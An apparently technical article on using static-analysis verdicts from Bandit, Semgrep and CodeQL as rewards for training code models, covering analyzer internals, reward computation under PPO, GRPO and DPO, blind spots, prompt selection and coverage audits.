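# Static-Analysis Verdicts as Reward Signals for Training Secure Code Models

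## How static analyzers and reward training work

A static analyzer is a program that inspects source code without running it and reports likely defects. Analyzers aimed at security are also called static application security testing (SAST) tools, and programmers run them in their editors and during code review. Language models write a growing share of software and often write it insecurely, as Lunghi, Djire and colleagues note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026). An analyzer can check a model's code as easily as a person's, and the result can serve as a training signal that pushes the model toward programs the analyzer passes.

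Suppose that someone asks a model for a function that looks up a user by the name given in a web request, and the model writes this (the numbers on the left only mark the lines):

```
1  import sqlite3
2  from flask import request
3
4  def find_user():
5      username = request.args.get("username")
6      query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + username + "'"
7      cursor = sqlite3.connect("app.db").cursor()
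8      cursor.execute(query)
9      return cursor.fetchone()
```

Line 5 uses Flask, a Python web framework, to read whatever the visitor sent. Line 6 pastes that text into a query in SQL, the language of databases, and line 8 runs the query. For an ordinary name the function works. But a visitor who sends `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is true for every row, so the function returns the record of somebody else. The repair is to hand the database the query and the value separately:

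```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?", (username,))
```

This flaw is an SQL injection, listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the catalogue of software weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A weakness is a kind of defect. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, use "vulnerability" only for a specific instance that an attacker can exploit. The 246 analyzers they survey detect 161 CWE types in total, but most focus on a few well-known ones, including injection.

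### Three analyzers on one function

Bandit is a free scanner for Python. It parses each file into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure as nested nodes. Line 6, for example, becomes an assignment that contains an addition that contains two strings and a variable. Small plugins then inspect the nodes. The SQL plugin, Bandit's *B608*, looks for SQL-like strings used in a string-building operation, such as `+`, `%`, `.format` or an f-string (a Python string with variables written inside it). An early version of the source code, Bandit's *injection_sql.py* (2014), uses a single regular expression to test whether a string resembles SQL. The expression matches `select` followed by `from`, `delete from`, `insert into` followed by `values`, or `update` followed by `set`. Line 6 matches the first pattern, so Bandit reports it.

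One more check in the plugin affects only the report's confidence, which is medium if the string is built directly inside a call to `execute` or `executemany` and low otherwise. Here the model built the string on line 6 and ran it on line 8, so the confidence is low. The plugin doesn't check where `username` came from, so Bandit would have reported the same thing if line 5 had been `username = "alice"`.

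A rule this literal depends on its exact wording, which changes over time. Bandit used to test each piece of an f-string separately, so it missed `f"SELECT {column_name} FROM foo WHERE id = 1"` because neither "SELECT " nor " FROM foo WHERE id = 1" matched the regular expression on its own. kfrydel (2022), a contributor, supplied a fix that tests the whole string. The next year, Bandit's *Flag str.replace as possible sql injection* (2023) extended the rule to queries built with `str.replace`, always at low confidence because legitimate uses are common. A model trained against Bandit before and after these changes would have received different scores for the same programs, which is a good reason to keep the same analyzer version throughout a training run.

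Semgrep, a scanner for many languages, works from rules that anyone can write. A rule is declarative: its author describes what the bad code looks like, and the engine does the searching. The description resembles ordinary code with gaps in it. Three dots stand for zero or more arguments or statements, as Semgrep's *Pattern syntax* explains, and a name that begins with a dollar sign captures a piece of code so that the rule can refer to it again, a device covered in Semgrep's *Ellipsis metavariables*. One rule for SQL injection, of which mcp-server-semgrep's *sqlalchemy-execute-raw-query* is a copy, contains this pair of patterns:

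```
$QUERY = $SQL + ...
$CONNECTION.execute($QUERY, ...)
```

The engine reports the second pattern wherever it occurs after the first. In the example, `$QUERY` captures the variable `query` on line 6, and line 8 passes it to `execute`, so the rule matches. (The rule's name mentions SQLAlchemy, a database library, but its patterns do not, and `$CONNECTION` matches any object.) This rule is stricter than Bandit's because it requires the string to be passed to `execute`, but it still doesn't check where the added text came from.

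Semgrep also has taint rules, which use three terms that most of the security literature relies on. A *source* is a place where untrusted data enters the program, a *sink* is a place where that data does harm, and a *sanitizer* is whatever makes the data safe in between. A taint rule lists patterns for each. Semgrep follows the data through assignments and function calls and reports any that reaches a sink without passing through a sanitizer. The free version tracks data only within a single function, and tracking across functions is a paid feature. If a rule names `sanitize_input(...)` as a sanitizer, Semgrep treats every expression of that form as clean, regardless of what the function does.

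CodeQL, which GitHub maintains, lets users query a program as data. GitHub's *About CodeQL* divides the work into building a database from the code, running queries against it, and interpreting the results. For Python, the extractor reads the source files directly, and for compiled languages it monitors the normal build. The finished database holds the syntax tree, the control flow graph (the orders in which statements can run) and the data flow graph. CodeQL uses the data flow graph to find the injection. Its nodes are the parts of the program that carry values at runtime, and an edge joins two nodes if a value can travel from one to the other. `username` and `query` each have a node, but an `if` statement has none because it carries no value.

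Plain data flow follows a value only as long as it stays the same, so it would stop at line 6, where `query` is a longer string than `username`. CodeQL's taint tracking therefore adds edges for steps that produce a new value influenced by the old one. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where taint tracking follows an untrusted `x` to `y` but ordinary data flow does not.

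A CodeQL query for this sort of flaw defines a source, a sink and, if needed, a barrier, CodeQL's term for the place where a sanitizer stops the flow. The libraries include many ready-made sources and sinks. GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python* lists one class for data that arrives over the network and another for calls that execute SQL. Line 5 belongs to the first class and line 8 to the second. GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024) uses the same call as line 5 as its example of an untrusted source. Taint flows from the request into `username`, then `query`, then `execute`, and CodeQL reports the path. In the repaired version, the username still reaches `execute`, but as a separate value, not as part of the SQL text, so CodeQL reports nothing. Bandit's rule and the Semgrep patterns don't match the repaired line either, because it doesn't build a string.

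The three tools can give different verdicts on code that builds a query without running it. In the GitHub discussion thread *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a developer complained that CodeQL passed a function that Bandit's B608 flagged. The function assembled a query string from its arguments and returned it. The CodeQL side replied that such code is completely safe in isolation, because a finding requires that user-controlled data enter the string and that the string reach a place that executes it. They also guessed that Bandit's approach gives more results and probably more false alarms. Both positions are defensible for a human reviewer, but the difference matters in training, because a prompt that asks only for a query string will produce programs that a Bandit-based reward can penalize and a CodeQL-based reward cannot.

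### What a finding contains

A finding is one report that a rule matched at a given place. Going by the published rules, the example function yields one from each tool:

| | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | B608 | sqlalchemy-execute-raw-query | py/sql-injection |
| Weakness | CWE-89 | CWE-89 | CWE-89 |
| Line | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Severity | medium | error | error (8.8 as a security score) |
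| Confidence | low | low | "precision: high" |

Severity is how bad the weakness is if it is real, and confidence is how likely it is to be real. CodeQL calls confidence "precision", as GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources* shows. These ratings are mostly labels that the rule's author assigned in advance, not measurements of the program being analyzed. Here, two tools give the same flaw low confidence and the third gives it a high rating.

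Analyzers report all of this in a form that a training script can read. According to Semgrep's *JSON and SARIF*, a finding also includes the file, the exact columns, a message in English and a field that shows whether to ignore it. A CodeQL finding can include the whole path from source to sink, according to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, and it also records whether something in the source code suppressed it. By default, CodeQL merges results with the same location and message into one, so a script that counts findings should allow for this.

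The *verdict* is the analyzer's overall answer for one program, such as flagged or clean, and someone has to decide which findings count toward it. In their experiments, Lunghi and colleagues kept only Bandit findings with at least medium severity and medium confidence. Under that filter, `find_user` gets a clean verdict. Moving the concatenation from line 6 into the call on line 8 changes nothing for an attacker, but it raises the confidence to medium, so the function is flagged.

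### Wrong verdicts

A *false positive* is a finding on code that is safe. Bandit produces one whenever a program joins a hard-coded table name to a SELECT statement. A *false negative* is a real weakness with no finding. GitHub's help page for its SQL query gives an example in which the programmer correctly passes the value separately but also puts quotation marks around the placeholder in the SQL text. GitHub classes this as vulnerable because the database library adds its own quotation marks. Bandit's rule and the Semgrep patterns above do not match this code.

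To count such errors one needs a *security oracle*, meaning a check that serves as the reference answer, for example a working exploit or a human review. Take 100 programs sampled from a model, of which the oracle finds 40 insecure. The counts are invented for the arithmetic:

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 24 | 6 (false positives) | 30 |
| Clean | 16 (false negatives) | 54 | 70 |
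| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 24 of 30, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%.

An analyzer's precision depends partly on the programs it checks, and training changes those programs. Suppose the model improves until only 10 of every 100 programs it writes are insecure, while the analyzer still flags 60% of insecure programs and 10% of secure ones. The analyzer then flags 6 insecure programs and 9 secure ones, so its precision has fallen to 40%. Precision measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reward signal near the end.

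Trainers accept these errors because the alternatives take more work to set up. An exploit test for `find_user` needs a running web server, a database with a table of users, a hostile input, and a way to tell whether the attack worked, and the next task needs a different set of all of these. BaxBench, one of the benchmarks that Lunghi and colleagues used, runs exploits against live applications in containers, but only for a fixed list of tasks. A static analyzer needs no runtime environment, test inputs, or reference solution. One SQL rule applies to every program a model writes, even when nobody has prepared an answer to the prompt, and a training run may need hundreds of thousands of scores.

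### From verdict to training update

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible program. A *rollout* is one program sampled from the policy to be scored, and its score is the *reward*. For now, the reward is 1 if the analyzer's verdict is clean and 0 if it is flagged. This is a poor reward by itself because an empty file also gets a clean verdict. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make programs with high rewards more probable.

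The policy update depends on each rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it did than expected. If the model always earns a reward of 1 on a prompt, another 1 gives an advantage of zero. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a separate value model to predict the reward and computes the advantage from the difference between the actual and predicted rewards. It then raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) that has a positive advantage and lowers the others. Because the rollouts came from a slightly older copy of the policy, PPO also clips the update. Once a token has become, say, 20% more or less probable than it was in that copy, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. The drawback of PPO is that the value model is often as large as the policy and has to learn at the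 same time.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of several rollouts for the same prompt and lets the group supply the expectation. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group with mean reward $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight versions of the user lookup, and the analyzer passes six and flags two, including `find_user`. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each clean program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each flagged one about −1.73. The update makes the string-building version less probable and the versions that pass values separately more probable, so the next batch of rollouts should contain fewer injections.

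If all eight programs are clean, or all eight are flagged, every reward equals the mean and the security signal for that prompt is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the verdict is the only thing in the reward, giving a clean program 10 instead of 1 changes nothing, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. All the tokens of a rollout usually share its advantage, so the training signal doesn't single out line 6, even though the analyzer's finding identified it. And if the other flagged program in the group was a false positive, a safe program received −1.73, the same advantage as the dangerous one.

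Direct preference optimization (DPO), which a group at Stanford published in 2023, does without rollouts during training. It starts from a fixed set of pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. With an analyzer as judge, $y_w$ could be the repaired lookup and $y_l$ the original `find_user`. For one pair the loss, which training tries to make small, is

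$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the preferred program has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected program. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off as the difference between the logarithms grows. At the start of training both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a difference of 20, the loss is about 0.13.

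The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two programs, so it can fall while both become less probable, provided that the rejected one drops proportionally more. The analyzer runs only before training starts, which makes a slow tool like CodeQL more practical. However, a wrong verdict stays in the data for every training pass, and may produce a pair that ranks the insecure program first.

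## Choosing the analyzer, the rules and the training prompts

A reward built on an analyzer can only train a model to avoid weaknesses that the analyzer reports. A weakness that the analyzer cannot report as configured is a *blind spot*, and a program that contains it earns the same reward as a secure one. Some blind spots come from the tool itself, and others from the trainer's choice of which rules to run and how severe or certain a finding must be to count. The training prompts matter as much as the tool, because a rule has no effect on the model if the model never writes code that triggers it.

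### Four analyzers compared

Research on this kind of training has used Amazon CodeGuru, a scanning service from Amazon Web Services, as well as Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used CodeGuru to judge programs written by a model they trained to reason about security before answering.

| | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | CodeGuru |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
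| Languages | Python | many | C and C++, C#, Go, Java, Kotlin, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python, Ruby, Rust, Swift | Python, as PurpCode used it |
| Rules | seven numbered groups | whatever the trainer loads | 497 security queries by default, 131 more in the extended suite (all languages) | 131 documented Python detectors |
| CWEs | mainly injection, cryptography, misconfiguration, cross-site scripting | depends on the rules | 170 by default, 32 more in the extended suite (all languages) | some detectors have no CWE |
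| Needs a build | no, but the file must parse | no | only for Go, Kotlin and Swift | not for Python |

The CodeQL totals come from the release notes in GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1* (2026). The totals for a single language are much smaller. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* lists 48 Python queries in the two suites together, with tags for about 50 different CWEs. That list is from a version of the documentation that GitHub retired in April 2026.

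CWE counts are easy to misread because one query can count toward several CWEs, and a CWE can be marked as covered when a rule detects only some forms of the weakness. CodeQL has one main query for path traversal, the flaw that lets an attacker request a file outside the intended folder. The Python query list gives that query five CWE numbers, but it appears under twelve in GitHub's *CWE coverage for Python*, which also lists queries under the broader categories above their own. GitLab's documentation for its own scanner explains that CWEs form a tree. Relative path traversal (CWE-23) is a child of path traversal (CWE-22), so a rule for the child covers only part of the parent.

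Analyzers cover far fewer weaknesses than MITRE's catalogue lists, even by generous counts. Liu and colleagues put the catalogue at 943 CWEs, while CodeGuru has 131 Python detectors. The ratio of these numbers is not a coverage rate, because several detectors can share a CWE and the catalogue includes hardware weaknesses that no Python program can have. CodeQL covers 202 CWEs across all its languages, about a fifth of the catalogue. Hermann and colleagues counted only 161 for 246 published analyzers together, so the counting method clearly matters. They also found that many of the tools' publications do not report limitations, which leaves the trainer to find out what the tools miss.

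A rollout is often a fragment with no project around it, so it matters whether the analyzer needs code that builds. CodeQL used to need a working build for compiled languages, but according to GitHub's *CodeQL code scanning for compiled languages*, it can now create its database directly from the source for C and C++, C#, Java and Rust. GitHub's *CodeQL scanning Rust and C/C++ without builds is now generally available* (2025) reports a success rate of over 70% for C and C++ across more than 10,000 repositories during the preview. A lone function whose header files do not exist is a harder case than a whole repository, so a trainer should measure the failure rate on real rollouts.

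Bandit doesn't require a build, but it must parse each file into a syntax tree. It skips files with syntax errors and reports no findings for them, so a script that only counts findings will score a broken program as clean.

A project starting today can't rely on CodeGuru. AWS's *codeguru-security* page gives November 20, 2025 as the end of support for CodeGuru Security and of access to its documentation. A related product, CodeGuru Reviewer, has accepted no new repositories since November 7, 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon CodeGuru Reviewer availability change*. Anyone who wants to reproduce PurpCode's training will probably have to use another analyzer, which will miss different vulnerabilities.

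### Weaknesses that leave nothing to match

The next table compares the three tools still available to new projects on eight kinds of weakness. The CodeQL column refers to its Python queries, except in the row for memory errors.

| Weakness | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection (CWE-78, CWE-89) | yes, from the shape of the code | yes, with a rule | yes, if user data reaches the command or query | data from a source the tool does not know |
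| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | yes, by the name of the call | yes, with a rule | yes, if user data reaches the call | a loading function that no rule names |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | yes | yes, with a rule | yes | a strong algorithm in the wrong place, or a missing salt |
| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | yes, largely by variable name | yes, with a rule | not in the standard suites since May 2025 | a password in a variable with a neutral name |
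| Path traversal (CWE-22) | no general check | yes, with a taint rule | yes | a check that exists but is too weak |
| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | no | only where a project has a fixed convention | no | almost everything |
| Memory errors (CWE-787, CWE-416) | no, Python only | some risky C calls | yes, for C and C++ | errors that depend on values known only at runtime |
| Logic flaws | no | only as project-specific rules | no | almost everything |

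The first five rows have something in common. The insecure program contains a recognizable thing, such as a call to `pickle.loads` or an outdated cipher, and a rule can name it. (Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from stored data, which is dangerous if an attacker wrote the data.) Missing authorization is different. Suppose a model writes this page for a shop:

```python
@app.route("/invoice/<int:invoice_id>")
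def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ?",
                     (invoice_id,)).fetchone()
    return render_template("invoice.html", row=row)
```

The query passes its value separately, the address accepts only whole numbers, and the function makes no dangerous calls. But any visitor can read any customer's invoice by changing the number in the address. If we replace `invoices` with `products`, the same function is a fine catalogue page. The difference is what the table means to the business, and the code does not contain that information. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *SPLASH* that flaws in model-written code are mostly omissions, such as a missing check, so there is no token to flag. In their tests, static analyzers reported the relevant CWE on 15% of insecure programs and 12% of secure ones.

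A missing check does become matchable if a project always writes the check in the same way. Semgrep rules can require that a pattern be absent. If every page of an application must carry the decorator `@login_required`, then this rule reports the pages without it:

```yaml
patterns:
  - pattern: |
      @$APP.route(...)
      def $F(...):
          ...
  - pattern-not: |
      @$APP.route(...)
      @login_required
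      def $F(...):
          ...
```

It would flag `show_invoice`, but also the login page, which has to be public. It would pass an invoice page that requires a login but shows every customer's invoices to any logged-in user. The training prompts would also have to mention the decorator, or the reward would penalize the model for not following a convention it had no information about.

Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, found gaps in CodeQL while testing seven models. They used 81 Python prompts, each targeting one of 12 common CWEs, and scanned the 567 resulting programs. CodeQL found no instances of six of the CWEs, and it had no query for three of those six. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to look for those six, and it reported 436 instances, including 210 of insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522) and 130 of unrestricted file uploads (CWE-434).

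I would not treat 436 as a count of the flaws CodeQL missed, because GPT-4o is an uncertain judge. The paper's discussion of its 51 SQL injections includes programs that pass the value separately from the query, which is the standard fix. Still, GitHub's Python coverage list has no query for CWE-434, and its only query for CWE-522 concerns logins to LDAP directories, so a CodeQL reward would miss most careless uploads and plain-text passwords. SQL injection and deserialization, also among the six, do have queries. One likely reason CodeQL missed such flaws anyway is that a short snippet often takes its data from a function argument, which CodeQL's standard queries generally do not treat as untrusted.

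Coverage can also shrink between versions. On May 30, 2025, GitHub disabled CodeQL's queries for hard-coded secrets, including the Python one (*CodeQL no longer detects hardcoded secrets*, 2025), because its separate secret scanner made them redundant (*Removing hardcoded secrets detection from CodeQL*, 2025). The decision is reasonable for customers who have both products, but a trainer who runs only CodeQL's standard suites can no longer detect this weakness. Morkonda and colleagues, who selected their own queries, found 82 instances of it in their 567 programs. Bandit still has three such checks, according to Debian's copy of its documentation: B105 for password strings, B106 for function arguments and B107 for default values.

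### Stock rules, custom rules and thresholds

CodeQL groups its queries into suites, and the default suite favours precision. According to GitHub's *CodeQL query help for Python*, the security-extended suite adds queries with slightly lower precision and severity, and the security-and-quality suite adds maintainability checks. Security-and-quality is a poor basis for a security reward because a plain flagged-or-clean verdict would penalize an unused local variable as much as an injection. Keeping only queries with a CWE number doesn't remove the maintainability checks, because they have CWE numbers too (an unused local variable comes under CWE-563).

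The choice between the default and extended suites is harder. Programmers prefer the default suite because false alarms waste their time. In training, a false alarm denies a safe program its reward, but if a rule is missing, the model has no chance to learn about that weakness. Which is worse depends on how often the policy writes code that triggers the false alarm, and that can't be found in the documentation. A sensible approach is to run the extended suite on a few thousand programs from the untrained policy, check a sample of each rule's findings by hand, and drop the rules that are mostly wrong on this policy's code, whichever suite they came from.

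Counting findings by rule also shows when a single mistake dominates the total. In the data of Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL reported 559 weaknesses, of which 381 were exposures of sensitive information (CWE-200). Of those 381, 69% came from running a Flask application in debug mode, which gives visitors an interactive console. That one setting therefore accounted for nearly half of all the findings. Bandit also has a rule for it, and an example in OpenStack's *bandit.plugins package* shows the finding with high severity and high confidence, so no severity or confidence threshold will remove it.

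A single verdict can let one finding hide another. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt end with `app.run(debug=True)` and only three contain an SQL injection. The analyzer flags all eight, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing about the injection. Telling the model in the prompt to omit the line that starts the server may be enough. Otherwise, the trainer needs a reward that counts rules separately.

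Severity thresholds usually remove whole weakness types. According to Morkonda and colleagues, GitHub sets its security score for a weakness type by collecting known vulnerabilities of that type and taking the 75th percentile of their scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (a 0 to 10 scale of seriousness). The score therefore describes past vulnerabilities and is the same for every program that the query flags. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser, gets 6.1, or "medium". Unsafe deserialization gets 9.8. A trainer who keeps only findings rated "high" or above drops cross-site scripting from training, however serious the flaw is in a particular program. Liu and colleagues kept findings of medium severity and above.

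A confidence threshold is at least meant to select findings that are likely to be true. But Bandit's confidence depends on the form of the code, which is how `find_user` got past the filter that Lunghi and colleagues used. I would therefore filter individual rules by their measured precision rather than by Bandit's own labels.

Custom detectors are the alternative to stock rules. CodeQL's stock queries work with the libraries they model. According to GitHub's *Supported languages and frameworks*, these include Flask, Django, FastAPI and several others for Python, and users can add sources and sinks for libraries not on the list. For training, the most useful addition is probably to treat a generated function's arguments as untrusted, so that the analyzer can flag code from a prompt that asks for one function. Bandit accepts custom plugins, and a Semgrep rule takes a few lines. REAL, a training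 framework described in the next sections, has its own detector.

Only its author has tested a detector written for one training run, whereas stock rules have had many users who could report mistakes. If the same detector also scores the finished model, its mistakes will not show up in the results. Custom rules make most sense where an audit has found a particular gap, and the independent evaluation should then use something other than those rules.

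### Prompts that trigger the rules

GRPO gets no security signal from a group whose verdicts all agree, so what matters for a prompt is the chance of a mixed group, in which the analyzer flags some rollouts and passes others. If the policy writes a flagged program with probability $p$, and the group has $n$ rollouts, that chance is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Share of programs flagged on the prompt | Chance that the group is mixed |
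| --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 99% | 8% |

Both ends of the table are useless for training, and the upper end, where the analyzer flags nearly every program, is a real problem. Rahman and colleagues sampled several programs from each of 12 models on 899 tasks with security tests. For 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure, every other sample for the task was also insecure. The task explained 57% of the variance in whether a working program was insecure, and the choice of model only 6%. These figures come from exploit-style tests, not an analyzer, so they don't translate directly into flagged rates. But they suggest that the choice of prompts largely determines how much insecure code a training run has to work with, and that many security prompts will produce only insecure programs at the start. Liu and colleagues put a supervised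 stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on examples that cite the relevant rule (for instance, use `yaml.safe_load`, not `yaml.load`). That should help get some secure programs into each group.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) reports a pilot study in which the security score could not distinguish one program from another. Sijwali and Saha used PPO to train a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, on competitive-programming problems, in which a program reads some input and prints an answer. The reward was 0.6 times a score for working code plus 0.4 times a security score derived from Bandit. They compared four versions of the model on 20 held-out prompts each. Bandit reported nothing on any of the programs, so every program got a security score of 1.0. Three of the four versions had a mean reward of 0.40, which is what a program gets from the security term alone.

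The prompts mostly explain this. A puzzle about sorting numbers involves no database, web request or stored password, so Bandit's rules have little to match. Calling `eval` on the input is about the least secure shortcut a solution could take.

The paper does not discuss a second explanation, which is that Bandit cannot analyze a file that does not parse. Only 45% of the programs from the supervised baseline were valid Python, and only 15% from one of the PPO versions, so Bandit never examined many of the "clean" programs. The same pattern appears in the paper's larger benchmark of existing models, where StarCoder2-7B wrote valid Python 20.2% of the time and was 99.7% clean, while DeepSeek-6.7B wrote valid Python 83.4% of the time and was 96.3% clean. The simplest fix is to give no security reward to a program that the analyzer cannot parse. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge the small sample,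 the absence of findings and the bias of the tasks, and they present the work as a test of the pipeline.

Liu and colleagues went the other way and built their prompts from code that the analyzer had already flagged. They gathered Python snippets from three places and kept only those in which CodeGuru confirmed a weakness:

| Where the code came from | Collected | Confirmed | Share | CWEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
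| OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% | 81 |
| Existing research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% | 4 more |
| RULE2CODE | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% | 5 more |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% | 90 |

For the OSV entries, they found the commit that repaired each vulnerability and took the code from just before it. Most of the research datasets were in other languages, chiefly C and C++, so they had DeepSeek-R1 translate about 58,000 snippets into Python. CodeGuru confirmed a weakness in only 3% of the translations. This is unsurprising because the typical C flaw is a memory error, and Python manages memory itself.

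RULE2CODE generates examples for rules that real code seldom breaks. For instance, CodeGuru has many detectors for misuse of AWS services, such as partly encrypted storage, but public datasets contain hardly any examples of it. For each such rule, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 the documentation and asked for code that violates the rule. The documentation came from MITRE's CWE entries and the analyzers' own rule pages. This produced 2,485 confirmed snippets, which added five CWEs and 16 CodeGuru detectors that the other sources had not triggered. The method is inexpensive and works with any analyzer that documents its rules. However, the model writes what the documentation describes, so the examples may look more like the manual than like code the policy would write by itself.

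They then turned the snippets into prompts, again with DeepSeek-R1. Some prompts are implicit and describe only what the program should do, such as run a shell command, while explicit ones demand the insecure method, for example `os.system`. DeepSeek-R1 generated the prompts over several turns, and each turn's prompts had to differ from the earlier ones. This produced about 69,000 secure-coding prompts, not counting the variants that try to trick the model with jailbreaks. To keep the later tests fair, they left out all snippets from four benchmarks used to evaluate models.

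The resulting 90 CWEs are 3.3 times as many as in the next-broadest dataset the researchers compared. But because the filter keeps only what CodeGuru confirms, the prompts leave out every weakness that CodeGuru cannot report. The filter removed three quarters of the OSV snippets, which came from code that somebody had patched for security reasons. Some of these will have lost the relevant lines when the researchers extracted them from their repositories, but others presumably contained flaws that CodeGuru has no rule for. The most common patterns in the final set include files that a program may fail to close, which is a real defect but much less serious than a flaw that lets an attacker steal a database.

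Even good prompts stop being useful as the model improves, because more of them produce only clean rollouts. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the number of prompts. After each batch they measure the fraction $l$ of prompts with mixed groups, meaning groups of rollouts that received different rewards. If they want $n$ useful prompts, they draw $n/l$ for the next batch. With a target of 64 and a fraction of one quarter, the next batch has 256 prompts. An earlier method, DAPO, sampled in rounds until it had enough mixed groups and discarded the surplus, which meant restarting the sampler and the analyzer each round. Drawing more prompts helps only if some of them still produce mixed groups, so it can't help with a rule that none of the prompts trigger.

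### Auditing coverage before training

Documentation lists what a tool should report. To find out what it does report in a given setup, the trainer can plant known flaws and look at the verdicts:

1. List the CWEs that the trained model is supposed to avoid. The list should come from the intended use of the model, for instance web backends, because a list copied from the analyzer's own coverage page can only confirm itself.
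2. For each CWE, write pairs of programs, one vulnerable and one fixed, that differ only in the repair. Confirm with a working exploit that the attack succeeds on the first and fails on the second, and check that both pass the same functional tests.
3. Vary the form. For SQL injection, build the query with `+`, with an f-string and with `.format`; build it inside the call and on an earlier line; take the value from a web request and from a function argument.
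4. Run the analyzer exactly as the training loop will run it, with the same version, rules, thresholds and wrapper script.
5. Sort the pairs by their two verdicts.

| Vulnerable program | Fixed program | Effect on training | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flagged | clean | the reward favours the repair | keep the rule |
| clean | clean | blind spot, no signal | add a rule or a second tool |
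| flagged | flagged | the repair earns nothing | find the rule that still fires, and narrow or drop it |
| clean | flagged | the reward favours the flaw | fix this before training |

The last row sounds far-fetched, but the example from the previous section can produce it. Take `find_user`, which passes a medium-confidence filter, and compare it with this repair, where `TABLE` is a constant that the programmer set to `"users"`:

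```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM " + TABLE + " WHERE username = ?", (username,))
```

The repair is safe because no user input enters the SQL text. But it builds a string inside the call to `execute`, so Bandit's confidence rises to medium and the same filter flags it. Training on those two verdicts would make the model more likely to write the injection.

The number of pairs also matters. If the analyzer flags all ten planted flaws of one type, and those ten are a representative sample of that type, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With thirty out of thirty, the lower limit rises to about 90%. Ten hand-written variants are enough to find a blind spot but too few to certify a rule. Taking some of the vulnerable programs from the policy's own output is better, because they have the forms the analyzer will check in training.

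The training prompts need the same kind of check. The trainer can check them by sampling eight programs per prompt from the untrained policy, running the analyzer, and counting, for each rule, how many prompts produced both flagged and unflagged programs. If a rule has almost no such prompts, the trainer has to write some, with RULE2CODE or by hand, or accept that this run will not teach the model to avoid that weakness.

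## Measuring how often the analyzer is wrong on model-written code

Measuring how often an analyzer is wrong on model-written code requires sampling that code, independently determining which programs are insecure, and comparing the results with the analyzer's verdicts. Planted flaws show what the analyzer can report in a given setup, but they don't measure its error rate on model-written programs, which contain a different mix of flaws in different forms.

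Researchers seldom measure how often static analyzers are wrong on model-written code. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) looked at nine 2025 studies of model-written code published in leading software engineering venues. Eight of the nine used static analyzers to judge the code. Some also had people inspect it but rarely reported how often the people and the tools disagreed.

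### A hand-checked sample of 1,080 programs

Firouzi and Ghafari then made the comparison in a paper for a workshop at SANER 2026, a software engineering conference. They took programs from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o answered prompts from two public collections, LLMSecEval and SecurityEval. GPT-4o had criticised and revised its own answers, the prompting method that gave the most secure code in that experiment. Each prompt targets one CWE, and Firouzi and Ghafari kept the 108 prompts whose CWE is among the 25 that MITRE ranks as most dangerous, with ten programs per prompt. One reviewer read all 1,080 programs, and a second independently read one program per prompt. The two agreed almost completely (Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

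The reviewers found 39% of the programs vulnerable. Semgrep flagged 40%, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but they were often different programs:

| | Recall | Precision | Secure programs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 11% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 32% |
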